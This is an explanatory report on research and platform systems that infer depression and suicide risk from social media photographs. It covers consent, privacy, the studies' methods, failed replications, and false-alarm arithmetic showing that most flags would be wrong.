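# Predicting Suicide Risk and Depression from Users' Photographs: Consent, Privacy and False Alarms

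## What is being predicted, by whom, and from which pictures

Some researchers have trained computer models to use the ordinary photographs people post on social media to estimate whether a person has depression or is at risk of suicide. The models use selfies and pictures of pets and family groups, even when nothing in them looks alarming. Large platforms also run automated systems that search posts, live video and chatbot conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, and a match sometimes leads to a call to the emergency services. Outside research studies, the people assessed usually have not asked to be, and no clinician is available to confirm or correct the result.

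The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Suicide data* that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, and that for each adult who died, more than 20 others may have attempted suicide. Researchers look for signs of risk in photographs mainly because many people at risk never say so openly online.

### Depression, suicide risk and the difference between screening and diagnosis

WHO's *Depression* describes a depressive episode as low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Ordinary changes of mood do not meet this description. WHO estimates that about 5% of adults had depression in 2019.

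"Suicide risk" is a looser term, because it can refer to several different events. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. It defines a suicide attempt as a nonfatal, potentially injurious act by which the person intends to die. In this report, suicide risk means the estimated chance that a person has serious suicidal thoughts or will attempt or die by suicide. A risk figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers measured. In *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models*, Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023) counted people as high-risk if their answers to a standard questionnaire passed a cut-off for severe suicidal ideation.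 Their model therefore estimates how someone would answer that questionnaire now. The researchers did not follow participants to see who later attempted suicide.

Screening means checking many people who have not asked for help in order to find the few who may need it, while a diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion about one patient. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that doctors screen all adults for depression, usually with a short questionnaire, but says every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis and judge how severe the illness is. It made no recommendation on screening for suicide risk because it found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms.

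British guidance is more restrictive still. In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised clinicians treating self-harm not to use risk tools or scales to predict future suicide or to decide whom to treat, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, dispute that advice, partly because the evidence review behind it included very few studies. Specialists still disagree about the value of these tools even when a clinician sees the patient in person.

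A model that works from a photo feed has much less information than a clinician. A clinician can ask why someone has been posting dark pictures, and may learn that the person has taken up night photography. A clinician can also take a history, including any previous suicide attempt, which the USPSTF calls the strongest predictor of a later death by suicide. Badian and colleagues acknowledge that such facts may never appear explicitly in everyday posts.

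Follow-up is missing too. The USPSTF warns that screening without adequate support afterwards may do harm. When Facebook's suicide-prevention programme was new, a spokesperson would not tell Scientific American whether the company would follow up with users to check whether its algorithms had been right. Finally, a clinician owes each patient a duty of care, an obligation to use reasonable skill for that patient's benefit, whereas a company that scans posts has not taken anyone on as a patient. Facebook openly acknowledged this. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) quotes the engineer Dan Muriello as saying, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis."

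The law professor Mason Marks compares suicide prediction by hospitals and companies in *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*. Hospitals train their models on medical records, work under the privacy rule of HIPAA (the American health-privacy law), and mostly use the results for research that an ethics board has approved. Companies train theirs on social media and other online data, outside HIPAA and without such approval, and use the results to trigger interventions.

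### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The simplest task is finding graphic images of self-harm, which Instagram banned in February 2019. That October, its head, Adam Mosseri, reported in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* that the company had built technology to find them. Instagram removed, hid or covered more than 834,000 items in the three months after the ban. The software only has to detect whether a picture breaks a rule, and the rule applies well beyond people in danger, since Instagram soon extended it to drawings, memes and film scenes. It also covers some people who are struggling. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies the ban on the most graphic images even to users seeking support, according to *Working with experts around the world to support our global community*. A match is therefore weak evidence about the poster's state of mind.

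Spotting a post that expresses suicidal intent requires a judgement about what the writer meant. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced software to detect such intent in posts and live streams. It treated friends' comments such as "Are you ok?" as a strong signal, and scored each post by its similarity to earlier posts that human reviewers had judged suicidal. According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), the best version gave 80% of the weight to features of the text and the rest to circumstances such as the number of reactions.

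Early on, Card writes, jokes such as complaints that homework made someone want to die set off so many false positives that the output was useless to reviewers. The engineers solved this by training the software on posts that users had reported and reviewers had then cleared. Throughout, the system learned from reviewers' verdicts, not from whether the person who wrote a post later came to harm.

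Scoring a person from ordinary photographs is a different task, because no single picture has to mean anything and the person may never have posted about distress. Badian and colleagues averaged features over a year of Facebook images, 177,220 of them from 841 consenting users. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017) used 43,950 photographs from 166 consenting users, 71 of whom had a history of depression. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation on Social Media* (2020) distinguishes research that judges one post from research that judges a user from a sample of posts, and places the second closer to risk assessment.

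Searches and chatbot conversations are far more direct evidence than photographs, because they contain what people type when they believe they are alone. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes an AI system built to find teenagers' conversations with the company's chatbot that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. An employee reviews each conversation it flags before Meta alerts a parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools.

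One recent experiment falls between this task and the scoring of photographs. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) captured the phone screens of 79 adults every five seconds during use and gave the screenshots to models that process both images and text. The screenshots showed what people were reading and typing, and all 79 participants had had suicidal thoughts or behaviours in the previous month. Good results on screenshots, chats or written posts would not show that holiday photographs contain the same information.

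In 2020 Instagram distinguished between judging a picture and judging a person. Tara Hopkins, its head of policy for Europe, told the Telegraph, in remarks relayed by GDPR Report, that the company used image-based technology to find graphic self-harm in the EU and the UK, and a more sophisticated system elsewhere. She said there were doubts whether European data protection law allowed the more sophisticated system, because it might amount to "making a judgement on someone's mental health". The company disagreed and believed that running it was in the public interest.

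In The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*, Hopkins was more precise about where a mental health assessment begins. In a small number of cases, a human reviewer would decide whether to send a user extra support, and regulators might regard that decision as a mental health assessment. On this account, a detector that hides a post is enforcing a rule, but the same detector becomes part of an assessment once its output goes to someone who considers whether the user needs help.

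Mosseri (2020) announced in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that Instagram's software would now hide or delete posts in the EU that probably broke the rules, but would not yet pass them to reviewers who could get people help. Instagram began passing such posts to reviewers in the UK in April 2022. A section below covers the legal argument behind the delay.

### What platforms say they scan

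Meta's standing account of its practice, *Suicide prevention*, covers posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram, where the software relies on signals such as phrases and worried comments. It also covers conversations with Meta's AI and teenagers' repeated searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. According to GDPR Report, Facebook's software outside the EU scans images as well as text for suicidal intent, but the task is still to judge a post.

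Meta has disclosed no system that scores a person's suicide risk or depression from everyday photographs. This doesn't prove that none exists, since Facebook also declined to give Scientific American details of how its algorithms and moderators worked. Snap and TikTok have joined Meta in a programme called Thrive, described in PhoneArena's *Meta launches Thrive program to share signals about violating suicide content*. As the title indicates, the companies share signals about content that breaks their rules, which leaves open what each does with its own users' photographs.

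### How to count the errors

Each of these systems flags posts or people as needing attention before anyone has confirmed that they do. Some flags will be wrong, and some people at risk will not be flagged. The table uses invented numbers for a system that checks 1,000 people.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

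- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that is at risk: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Sensitivity**, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people at risk whom the system flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people not at risk whom the system leaves alone: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of flagged people who really are at risk: 60 of 150, or 40%.

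The 90 people in the top row who are not at risk are the false positives, or false alarms. The system does not flag nine in ten of the people who are not at risk, but most of its flags are still wrong because those people far outnumber the people at risk. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the system, so the same software can perform tolerably in a clinic and badly across a whole platform.

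Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, as Reece and Danforth point out. The system in the table is right about 870 people out of 1,000. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 900, but it would miss all 100 people it was meant to find.

Most models give each person a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more people at risk but adds false alarms, so a sensitivity figure is not very informative on its own. These measures also require a way to determine who is really at risk. The USPSTF reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% for the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, when compared with an interview. Badian and colleagues compared their predictions with a questionnaire that volunteers filled in online, while Facebook's classifier was compared with a reviewer's opinion of a post. Percentages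 from the three are not comparable, and none of them measures success at predicting suicide.

### Collecting, inferring and acting

Before a person's photographs can lead to an intervention, someone has to collect them, a model has to infer a risk from them, and someone has to act on the inference. In a doctor's surgery, the patient is present for all three steps and can object at any point. Online, the steps can be far apart and carried out by different people, and agreeing to one does not imply agreeing to the next.

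Collecting users' photographs raises questions about consent and privacy even if nobody calculates a risk score from them. People post pictures for friends, usually without thinking they might be used to assess health, and many pictures include people other than the user who posted them. Photographs are also hard to anonymize. Reece and Danforth warned their volunteers that they could hardly guarantee anonymity, and Badian and colleagues do not share their images with other researchers because the images identify people.

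Inferring depression or suicide risk from photographs produces a new statement about someone's health that neither the person nor a clinician supplied. True or false, it can cause trouble, for instance if an employer or insurer obtains it. A user might be content for strangers to see a photograph and still object to anyone deriving a depression score from it.

Responses range from showing a helpline number to asking the police for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Meta says it made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025 because of posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide. It also alerts parents, even when a teenager's meaning is ambiguous, and accepts that some will be alerted when there is no real cause for concern.

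## How a model turns photographs into a risk score

Software first turns each photograph into numbers that a model can use. Researchers decide which numbers to extract, combine them over a day or a year of someone's posting, and train a statistical model on people whose mental health they already know something about. The trained model can then score someone new. Two published studies give enough detail to follow each step. Reece and Danforth's study of depression (2017) relied on simple measurements such as brightness, while Badian and colleagues (2023), who studied suicide risk, used a neural network to match each picture with short captions. Their technology looks dated in late 2026, but researchers still cite both studies, and most of the doubts about them also apply to newer models.

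### Colour, faces and likes on Instagram

Reece and Danforth recruited volunteers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran one survey for people who had been diagnosed with depression and another for people who never had. The first group also filled in a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms, the CES-D, and gave the exact or approximate date of their first diagnosis. Volunteers who agreed to share their photographs logged in to Instagram through an app, which copied everything they had posted.

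Earlier psychology experiments had linked low mood with dark and grey colours, and depression with withdrawal from social life, so the researchers chose measurements that might capture both. Software averaged three properties over all the pixels in a picture: hue (a colour's position on a scale from red to blue and purple), saturation (how vivid or grey it is) and brightness. A face detector counted faces as a rough measure of social contact. The researchers also recorded likes, comments, the number of posts per day, and whether the user had applied one of Instagram's filters, which change a picture's colour and tint.

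Reece and Danforth treated each "user-day", which combines everything one person posted on one day, as one case. Using a whole posting history seemed wrong because people diagnosed with depression aren't necessarily depressed every day for years, and a single photograph seemed too little to go on. The photographs made up 24,713 user-days, 13,230 of them from the 71 people in the depressed group.

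Several features distinguished the depressed group in a regression, which estimates how much each feature matters when the others stay fixed. The depressed group's pictures were bluer, greyer and darker. They drew more comments but fewer likes, and more of them contained a face. Depressed users applied filters less often, and when they did, they favoured Inkwell, which turns a picture black and white, while the comparison group favoured Valencia, which lightens a picture.

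The raw averages, from the supplement to a 2016 preprint of the study, are much less striking.

| Average per user-day | Depressed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hue (higher is bluer) | 0.345 | 0.338 |
| Saturation (lower is greyer) | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| Brightness (lower is darker) | 0.535 | 0.547 |
| Photographs with a face | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Face count | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Photographs with a filter | 0.83 | 0.87 |
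| Comments | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Likes | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Posts | 1.88 | 1.67 |

The standard deviation of brightness across user-days was about 0.14, more than ten times the difference between the groups. The differences in hue and saturation were even smaller. A difference of this size can be statistically reliable across 24,713 observations and still be almost useless for judging one person's pictures. The observations were also not fully independent, since they came from only 166 people.

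Some of the measurements were crude. When the researchers checked 400 photographs by hand, the face detector was right only about 60% of the time when it reported a face. Hue is hard to average because it is measured around a circle, so red sits at both the start and the end of the scale. If the software took a plain average, a picture containing two slightly different reds could come out as blue-green.

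A side experiment casts doubt on the intuitive idea that blue, grey and dark photographs are linked to depression because they look sad. Other paid workers, who knew nothing about the volunteers, rated 13,184 of the photographs for how happy, sad, interesting and likable they seemed. On average, they rated the depressed group's photographs as sadder and less happy, but these ratings had almost no correlation with colour or brightness.

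### What the "70%" counted

Reece and Danforth used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features. They trained it on a random 70% of the user-days and tested it on the other 30%.

The researchers built two versions of the model. The all-data model used everyone's full posting history. However, people who know their diagnosis may start to present themselves as depressed online, and the software would then be detecting a deliberate style. The pre-diagnosis model therefore used only the photographs the depressed group posted before their first diagnosis, along with the comparison group's full histories. For context, the researchers compared both models with a pooled analysis of 118 studies of how well general practitioners recognise depression without a questionnaire.

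| | All-data model | Pre-diagnosis model | General practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | User-days | User-days | Patients |
| Share from depressed people | 54% | 38% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 69.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Specificity | 47.8% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 54.1% | 42% |

Reece and Danforth reported that, out of 100 daily observations, the all-data model correctly flagged 37, raised 23 false alarms and missed 17. It correctly left the other 23 unflagged, so it was right 60 times out of 100. Flagging every observation would have been right about 54 times. The model flagged more than half of the observations from people with no history of depression.

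The 70% figure refers to days of participants' data, but newspapers applied it to people. Thompson (2017), in *Instagram photos may offer snapshot of mental health*, reported that the software "accurately diagnosed people with depression seven out of 10 times". Fortune (2017) wrote that the tool could identify depression in 70% of the participants, while doctors succeeded only 42% of the time. An endnote in the published article explains that the researchers wrote "participants" for readability when they meant participants' data grouped by day. The study did not report how many of the 71 people the model would have identified.

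The comparison between the model and doctors confuses two measures. Reece and Danforth encouraged the mistake by giving 42% in their text as the share of depressed patients whom doctors diagnose correctly. Their table lists 42% as the doctors' positive predictive value, the share of patients diagnosed with depression who have it, and puts the doctors' sensitivity at 51%. The arithmetic supports the table. The model correctly identified more of the depressed cases than doctors did (70% against 51%) but far fewer of the healthy ones (48% against 81%). Its positive predictive value was higher because an unusually large share of its cases came from depressed people. If that share had been 22%, as in the doctors' studies, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a value of about 27%. Reece and Danforth called the comparison informal and not statistically robust.

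The random split of the data creates a more basic problem. The average volunteer contributed about 149 user-days, some of which went into the training set and some into the test set. A random forest can then learn that a certain mix of likes, filters and colours belongs to one person, and label that person's other days accordingly. Screening would require the model to assess people who were not in its training data, and the study did not test that.

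The pre-diagnosis model uses the depressed group's photographs only up to their first diagnosis, which for nine in ten came between 2013 and 2015, while the comparison group's photographs run to early 2016. Instagram changed over that time, so a model could score well by separating old photographs from recent ones. Depressed users applied more filters than the comparison group before diagnosis (0.91 filtered photographs a day against 0.87) but fewer over their whole histories, which may mean only that filters were going out of fashion. Likes could mislead in the same way, because older accounts tend to collect more followers. The greyness reported in headlines is also absent from the raw pre-diagnosis averages, where saturation was 0.348 in the depressed group and 0.347 in the comparison group.

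The make-up of the depressed group is uncertain, because the exclusion rule differs between the preprint and the published article. According to the preprint, Reece and Danforth excluded people who scored 21 or lower on the CES-D, which would leave those with substantial current symptoms. According to the published article, they excluded people who scored 22 or higher, which would remove exactly those people. The preprint's version makes more sense, since the researchers cite 22 as the best cut-off for identifying clinically relevant depression. But someone who read only the published article would get the opposite idea of whom the model had learned to recognise.

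### Twenty-four captions for each Facebook picture

Badian and colleagues dealt with several of these problems by treating each person as one case, testing their model on people who were not in its training data, and choosing features that a clinician could interpret.

Badian and colleagues took their data from an earlier project on written posts, for which they had recruited 2,685 Mechanical Turk workers in 2018. They measured suicide risk with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of six yes-or-no questions. The first two cover any suicidal thoughts, however vague. Anyone who reports such thoughts gets four more about concrete ideas and plans, and the researchers counted people who answered yes to any of those four as high-risk. After removing inattentive respondents and people who had posted fewer than 39 images, they had 841 people, of whom 92 (10.9%) were high-risk.

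To describe the pictures, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that its developers trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Given a picture and several candidate captions, CLIP works out how well each caption fits and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. People normally use it to recognise objects. Badian and colleagues used it to fill in a sort of form about every photograph, with 24 captions in nine groups:

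- For every picture, five captions covered its content (one person, several people, an animal, an object or text), two its brightness and two its feeling, positive or negative.
- For pictures of one person, the captions covered whether it was a selfie, whether the person looked happy or sad, and whether the person was a child, an adult or elderly.
- For pictures of several people, they covered whether it was a selfie, whether the people looked happy or sad, and whether they were a family, friends, a couple or colleagues.

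One example picture from the internet scored 0.92 for "an image of people", 0.97 for "a bright photo", 0.92 for "a selfie" and 0.96 for "a photo of a family". Captions that did not apply, such as those about a lone person, scored zero. The software then averaged each caption's scores over all the pictures a user had uploaded in a year, which produced 24 numbers per user for the year.

The last step was a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics. It multiplies each of the 24 numbers by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

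risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₄x₂₄

Here x₁ to x₂₄ are the user's averages and the b values are the constant and weights that best separate the high-risk people from the others in the training data. A positive weight on "a dark photo" means that the score rises as a user's pictures get darker. The researchers trained the model on 634 people and tested it on the other 207, then repeated this 1,000 times with a different random split. (They describe 634 as 70% of the sample, though it is 75%.)

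The main measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen high-risk person a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 24-caption model reached 0.720. A regression on CLIP's raw output, without captions, reached 0.696, and ResNet, an older and widely used image network, reached 0.623. The reported margin of error for the best model is narrow (0.716 to 0.724), but it comes from reshuffling the same 841 people, so it does not measure how much the AUC might change in a new sample.

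Badian and colleagues turned scores into flags by choosing a cut-off that kept sensitivity at around half. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 0.515, specificity was 0.829 and positive predictive value was 0.295. If these rates held for all 841 people, the model would flag about 47 of the 92 at high risk and about 128 of the 749 others. Roughly seven in ten flags would be wrong, in a sample with a far larger share of high-risk people than most populations.

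The paper incorrectly gives the mean number of images posted per person as 124. Dividing the 177,220 images among 841 people gives about 211, which is consistent with the paper's averages of 243 for the high-risk people and 207 for the others. The 124 may be a median mislabeled as a mean. The error does not affect the model.

### What raised the score

Each of the 24 numbers corresponds to a plain caption, so the researchers could check which captions differed between the groups. They compared the groups' averages for each caption across the whole sample and found 11 distinct differences. They then put those 11 captions into a single regression to see which still distinguished the groups after accounting for the others.

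| Caption | High-risk group | Everyone else | Significant in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 0.42 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Dark photo | 0.50 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Sad person | 0.47 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Selfie, several people | 0.33 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Elderly person | 0.40 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Friends | 0.27 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Family | 0.25 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Several people | 0.25 | 0.27 | Yes |
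| Selfie, one person | 0.66 | 0.58 | No |
| Child | 0.56 | 0.49 | No |
| Sad people, in a group | 0.30 | 0.41 | No |

The researchers expected people at risk to post pictures with more negative emotion and fewer signs of belonging, in line with a theory that ties suicide risk to emotional pain and broken relationships. Much of the table fits this prediction, with high-risk users posting darker and more negative pictures, and fewer of families. The researchers acknowledge that, contrary to their prediction, the high-risk group scored higher for "a photo of friends".

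High-risk users' group pictures looked much less sad than other people's, although this difference dropped out of the joint regression. The researchers interpreted selfies as a possible sign of loneliness, but selfies with several people stayed in the regression and solo selfies did not. The evidence on family pictures is also weaker than it seems. In the joint regression, the printed weight for "family" (−0.036) is smaller than its standard error (0.0587), which would normally mean no detectable effect, yet the table reports a highly significant one. The row for "several people" has the same problem, so at least one printed number in each row must be a mistake.

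CLIP's scores change with a caption's wording, so "a bright image" and "the image is bright" can give different results. The researchers tested phrasings on ten pictures from the internet until they were satisfied. They also wrote captions for established risk factors such as drug abuse and earlier suicide attempts, but neither CLIP nor the human experts could detect these, probably because the photographs did not show them. The score is therefore based on the mood and company visible in the photographs.

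### What else the features could be measuring

In both studies, a feature can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to mental health. Badian and colleagues' high-risk group was younger than the rest (an average age of 33, against 37) and earned less (about $44,000 a year, against $58,000). Younger people may well take more selfies and more pictures at night. The researchers compared their model with other image models and with random scores, but not with a simple prediction from age and income, so it is unclear how much the photographs added.

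The vividness of people's photographs varies with age and gender. Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) found in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* that vividness correlated more strongly with age (0.32) than with depression (−0.18), and that women's pictures were less vivid than men's. Reece and Danforth recorded gender for their comparison group, 65% of whom were women, but not for their depressed group. If the depressed group had a higher proportion of women, which is quite possible, some of the greyness in its photographs could reflect gender.

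Muted colour is not specific to depression either. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* reports that patients with established psychiatric diagnoses who donated their Instagram data also had less colourful and less saturated pictures than healthy volunteers. A detector that responds to grey pictures might flag people with other conditions, or people who like black-and-white photography.

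The psychological evidence for the colour hypothesis is weaker than the 2017 study suggests. Reece and Danforth cite *The Manchester Color Wheel* (Carruthers, Morris and colleagues, 2010) as evidence that depressed people prefer darker and greyer colours. When that team asked some of their subjects to choose again two weeks later, only 34% picked the same colour they felt "drawn to", 46% the same favourite and 64% the same colour for their mood. The figures rose to between 59% and 78% if a close neighbour also counted. The team also found that shade mattered more than colour group, so dark blue could be closer in mood to dark brown than to pale blue. Hue alone, one of Reece and Danforth's main features, does not capture that difference. Earlier studies also disagree about which colour is linked to depression. *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* cites one that found a link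 with yellow and another that found a link with darker shades.

The samples may not represent users in general. Both studies recruited paid online workers, and Badian and colleagues acknowledge that such workers report more mental health problems than other people. Their final sample was 83% female. They required at least 39 images, the median for the sample, which excluded people who post little, including anyone who stops posting when unwell. Reece and Danforth accepted only participants with American internet addresses, and warned that their results might hold only for people who had sought a diagnosis. What counts as a normal photograph varies between countries and age groups, and neither study tested its model outside its own sample.

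Fashions, cameras and photo-editing software also change. Reece and Danforth warned that such models degrade unless they are recalibrated often, and asked readers not to treat their findings as "enduring facts". Their data are now more than ten years old.

In both cases, the predictions were tested against what people said about themselves. Badian and colleagues compare their AUC of 0.720 with the 0.56 to 0.58 typical of 50 years of conventional suicide research. But matching a questionnaire someone has just filled in is easier than predicting what that person will do later.

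### Attempts to repeat the findings

Guntuku and colleagues came closest to replicating the Instagram result, although they used Twitter. They criticised Reece and Danforth for grouping images by day when depression had been measured only once per person, and grouped images by person instead. They studied two sets of users. The first had filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires, and 560 of them had posted at least 20 images. The second set, of 4,132 people, had no questionnaires, so the researchers estimated each person's depression from the language of their tweets, using a model they had trained on Facebook posts.

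The larger set seemed to support the colour findings. People with higher estimated depression posted more greyscale pictures and more with duller and fewer colours. They also posted more animals and images of text, and fewer pictures of sport, meals and beaches. The best image model's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the estimated depression scores. In the smaller set, where people had described their own symptoms, none of these links remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of features they tested. The best prediction of depression had a correlation of 0.17 with the questionnaire scores, so the images accounted for less than 3% of the variation in those scores.

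Guntuku and colleagues concluded that future studies need larger samples, which is fair, since 560 people may be too few to detect weak effects. But their language model's estimates correlated at only 0.12 with questionnaire scores for depression, so an image model that reproduces those estimates well is learning to predict how people write rather than how they feel. The abstract leads with the results from the larger set, so someone who read only the abstract would get a much more optimistic picture.

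In *Detection of Suicidal Ideation on Social Media*, Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues trained an image classifier on 90,000 Instagram pictures, some collected with suicide-related keywords, and averaged its scores over each user's images for 252 Spanish-speaking Twitter users. Annotators, including clinicians, had sorted these users by reading their tweets, without meeting them. The average score separated users who seemed at risk from random users (P = 0.002), but barely separated them from users who only discussed suicide, for example by sharing news about it (P = 0.05). The researchers suggest that both groups post similar images. A score like this may detect interest in the topic, in which case it would produce false alarms for journalists, campaigners and people supporting a friend.

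No independent team appears to have repeated Badian and colleagues' test with the same method on a new group of people.

### Newer models and unfamiliar people

Researchers have since moved away from hand-picked features and from photographs alone. *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (2025) combines Twitter users' profiles and past tweets with the words that appear inside the images they post. Much of an image's value in this system comes from its text, which average brightness doesn't capture. *A Time-Aware Multilingual Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection on Social Media*, a preprint on Indian users, combines text, images and posting times, and reports an AUC of 0.74, better than models that used text alone. *VIS-DICT* (2026) addresses the many posts that have a picture without words or words without a picture, and still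 cites the Instagram colour findings as a reason to include images. It is hard to tell from the results of these combined systems how much photographs contribute by themselves.

Other recent work assesses the content of an image rather than the person who posted it. *FigSIM* (2026), for example, is a dataset for grading the severity and figurative language of memes about suicide.

Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so in principle one could be shown a photograph and asked whether the person is depressed. *AI-Driven Early Mental Health Screening with Limited Data* (2024) tested this on selfies from women with high-risk pregnancies, most of whom supplied a single photograph. The researchers concluded that the models were not suitable for assessing depression and anxiety directly, and used them to analyse faces instead. They also retrained networks that others had built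 to recognise facial expressions. The selfies came from clinic patients, so they differ from pictures people choose to post, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

The most informative recent experiment used screenshots. Jacobucci and colleagues asked participants up to six times a day, for 28 days, how strongly they were thinking about suicide at that moment. They then trained several models to predict each answer from the screenshots of the previous two hours, using about 2.5 million images from 70 people. Any answer above the lowest possible score counted as suicidal thoughts.

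In one test, the models learned from the first 70% of each person's answers and predicted the last 30%. The best image model reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.79 for the best model that used only the text on the screen. In the other test, the model learned from half of the participants and made predictions about the other half. Its AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. A much simpler method reached an AUC of 0.62 on new people. It selected screenshots by counting words from a list of 276 crisis-related terms, then analysed their text.

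The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86 when the researchers replaced every prediction with that participant's own average. Much of the model's success therefore came from learning which people often had suicidal thoughts, and it had access to their earlier answers. For the 39 people whose answers varied during the test period, the model distinguished their worse moments from their better ones with a median AUC of 0.70. It did detect some changes within a person, but only after a period in which that person had told the researchers how they felt.

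These results make the random split in the 2017 Instagram study look more serious, because they show how much worse a model can perform on unfamiliar people than on familiar ones. They do not directly contradict the 0.720 that Badian and colleagues obtained on people outside the training data. All of Jacobucci and colleagues' participants had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviours, and telling such people apart is harder than picking out 92 high-risk people from a more mixed group.

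Jacobucci and colleagues think that the signs of risk on a phone differ from person to person, so an app or habit that is a warning sign for one user is harmless for another. They say they cannot rule out that about 35 people were too few for a model to learn what people have in common. Their participants were also mostly white and came from one part of the American Midwest. The vision-language models they trained had at most a few billion parameters, and the largest model they tried without training had 30 billion, so the strongest systems of 2026 might do better. None of these studies tested whether even those systems could assess a stranger from ordinary posted photographs.

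## Why most flags would be wrong

If a platform ran Badian and colleagues' model on all of its users, and the model did as well with them as with the study's volunteers, more than seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. Seven in ten were wrong in the study, and people at risk make up a smaller share of the general population than of the sample.

### The calculation

Three quantities determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right:

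positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The part before the slash is the share of the population that the system flags correctly. The part after it adds the share that the system flags by mistake.

At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the photograph model had a sensitivity of 0.515 and a specificity of 0.829. If 1% of one million users were at risk, the model would flag 5,150 of those 10,000 people and miss 4,850. It would also flag 17.1% of the other 990,000 users, or about 169,000 false alarms. About 3% of the roughly 174,000 flags would be right.

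| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | People at risk missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,575 | 170,145 | 2,425 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 5,150 | 169,290 | 4,850 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 25,750 | 162,450 | 24,250 | 13.7% |
| 10.9% (as in the study) | 56,135 | 152,361 | 52,865 | 26.9% |

These figures are an illustration. Nobody has tested the model on a general population, and each row assumes, probably generously, that its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same there. (For their own sample the researchers report 29.5%, slightly more than the formula gives, probably because they averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data.)

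The number of flags hardly depends on how many people are at risk. From the first row to the third, the number of people at risk rises tenfold, but the number of flags rises by only 9%, so a platform could not tell how much distress its users were in by counting flags.

A flag does provide some evidence of risk. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (0.515 / 0.171), is about 3, so a flag roughly triples the odds that a person is at risk. With a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 3 to 99. A flagged user is therefore about three times as likely as the average user to be at risk, but is still about 97% likely not to be.

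### How common suicide risk is

The right base rate depends on which event counts as being at risk. SAMHSA (2026), the US government agency for mental health and addiction services, publishes an annual survey of more than 60,000 people, based on self-reported experience. *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, by Butt, Randall and colleagues, gives the equivalent figures from England's official survey of 2023/4. The last column below shows the result of applying the photograph model's sensitivity and specificity to each rate.

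| Group | Event in the past year | Base rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% | 14% |
| US adults | Suicide attempt | 0.9% | 3% |
| US, aged 12 to 17 | Serious thoughts of suicide | 10.3% | 26% |
| US, aged 12 to 17 | Suicide attempt | 2.9% | 8% |
| England, aged 16 to 74 | Suicidal thoughts | 6.7% | 18% |
| England, aged 16 to 74 | Suicide attempt | 1.0% | 3% |

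The rows for attempts are especially hypothetical, because nobody knows how well a model trained on answers about suicidal thoughts would identify people who attempt suicide. The model used in the rows for teenagers was trained on adults.

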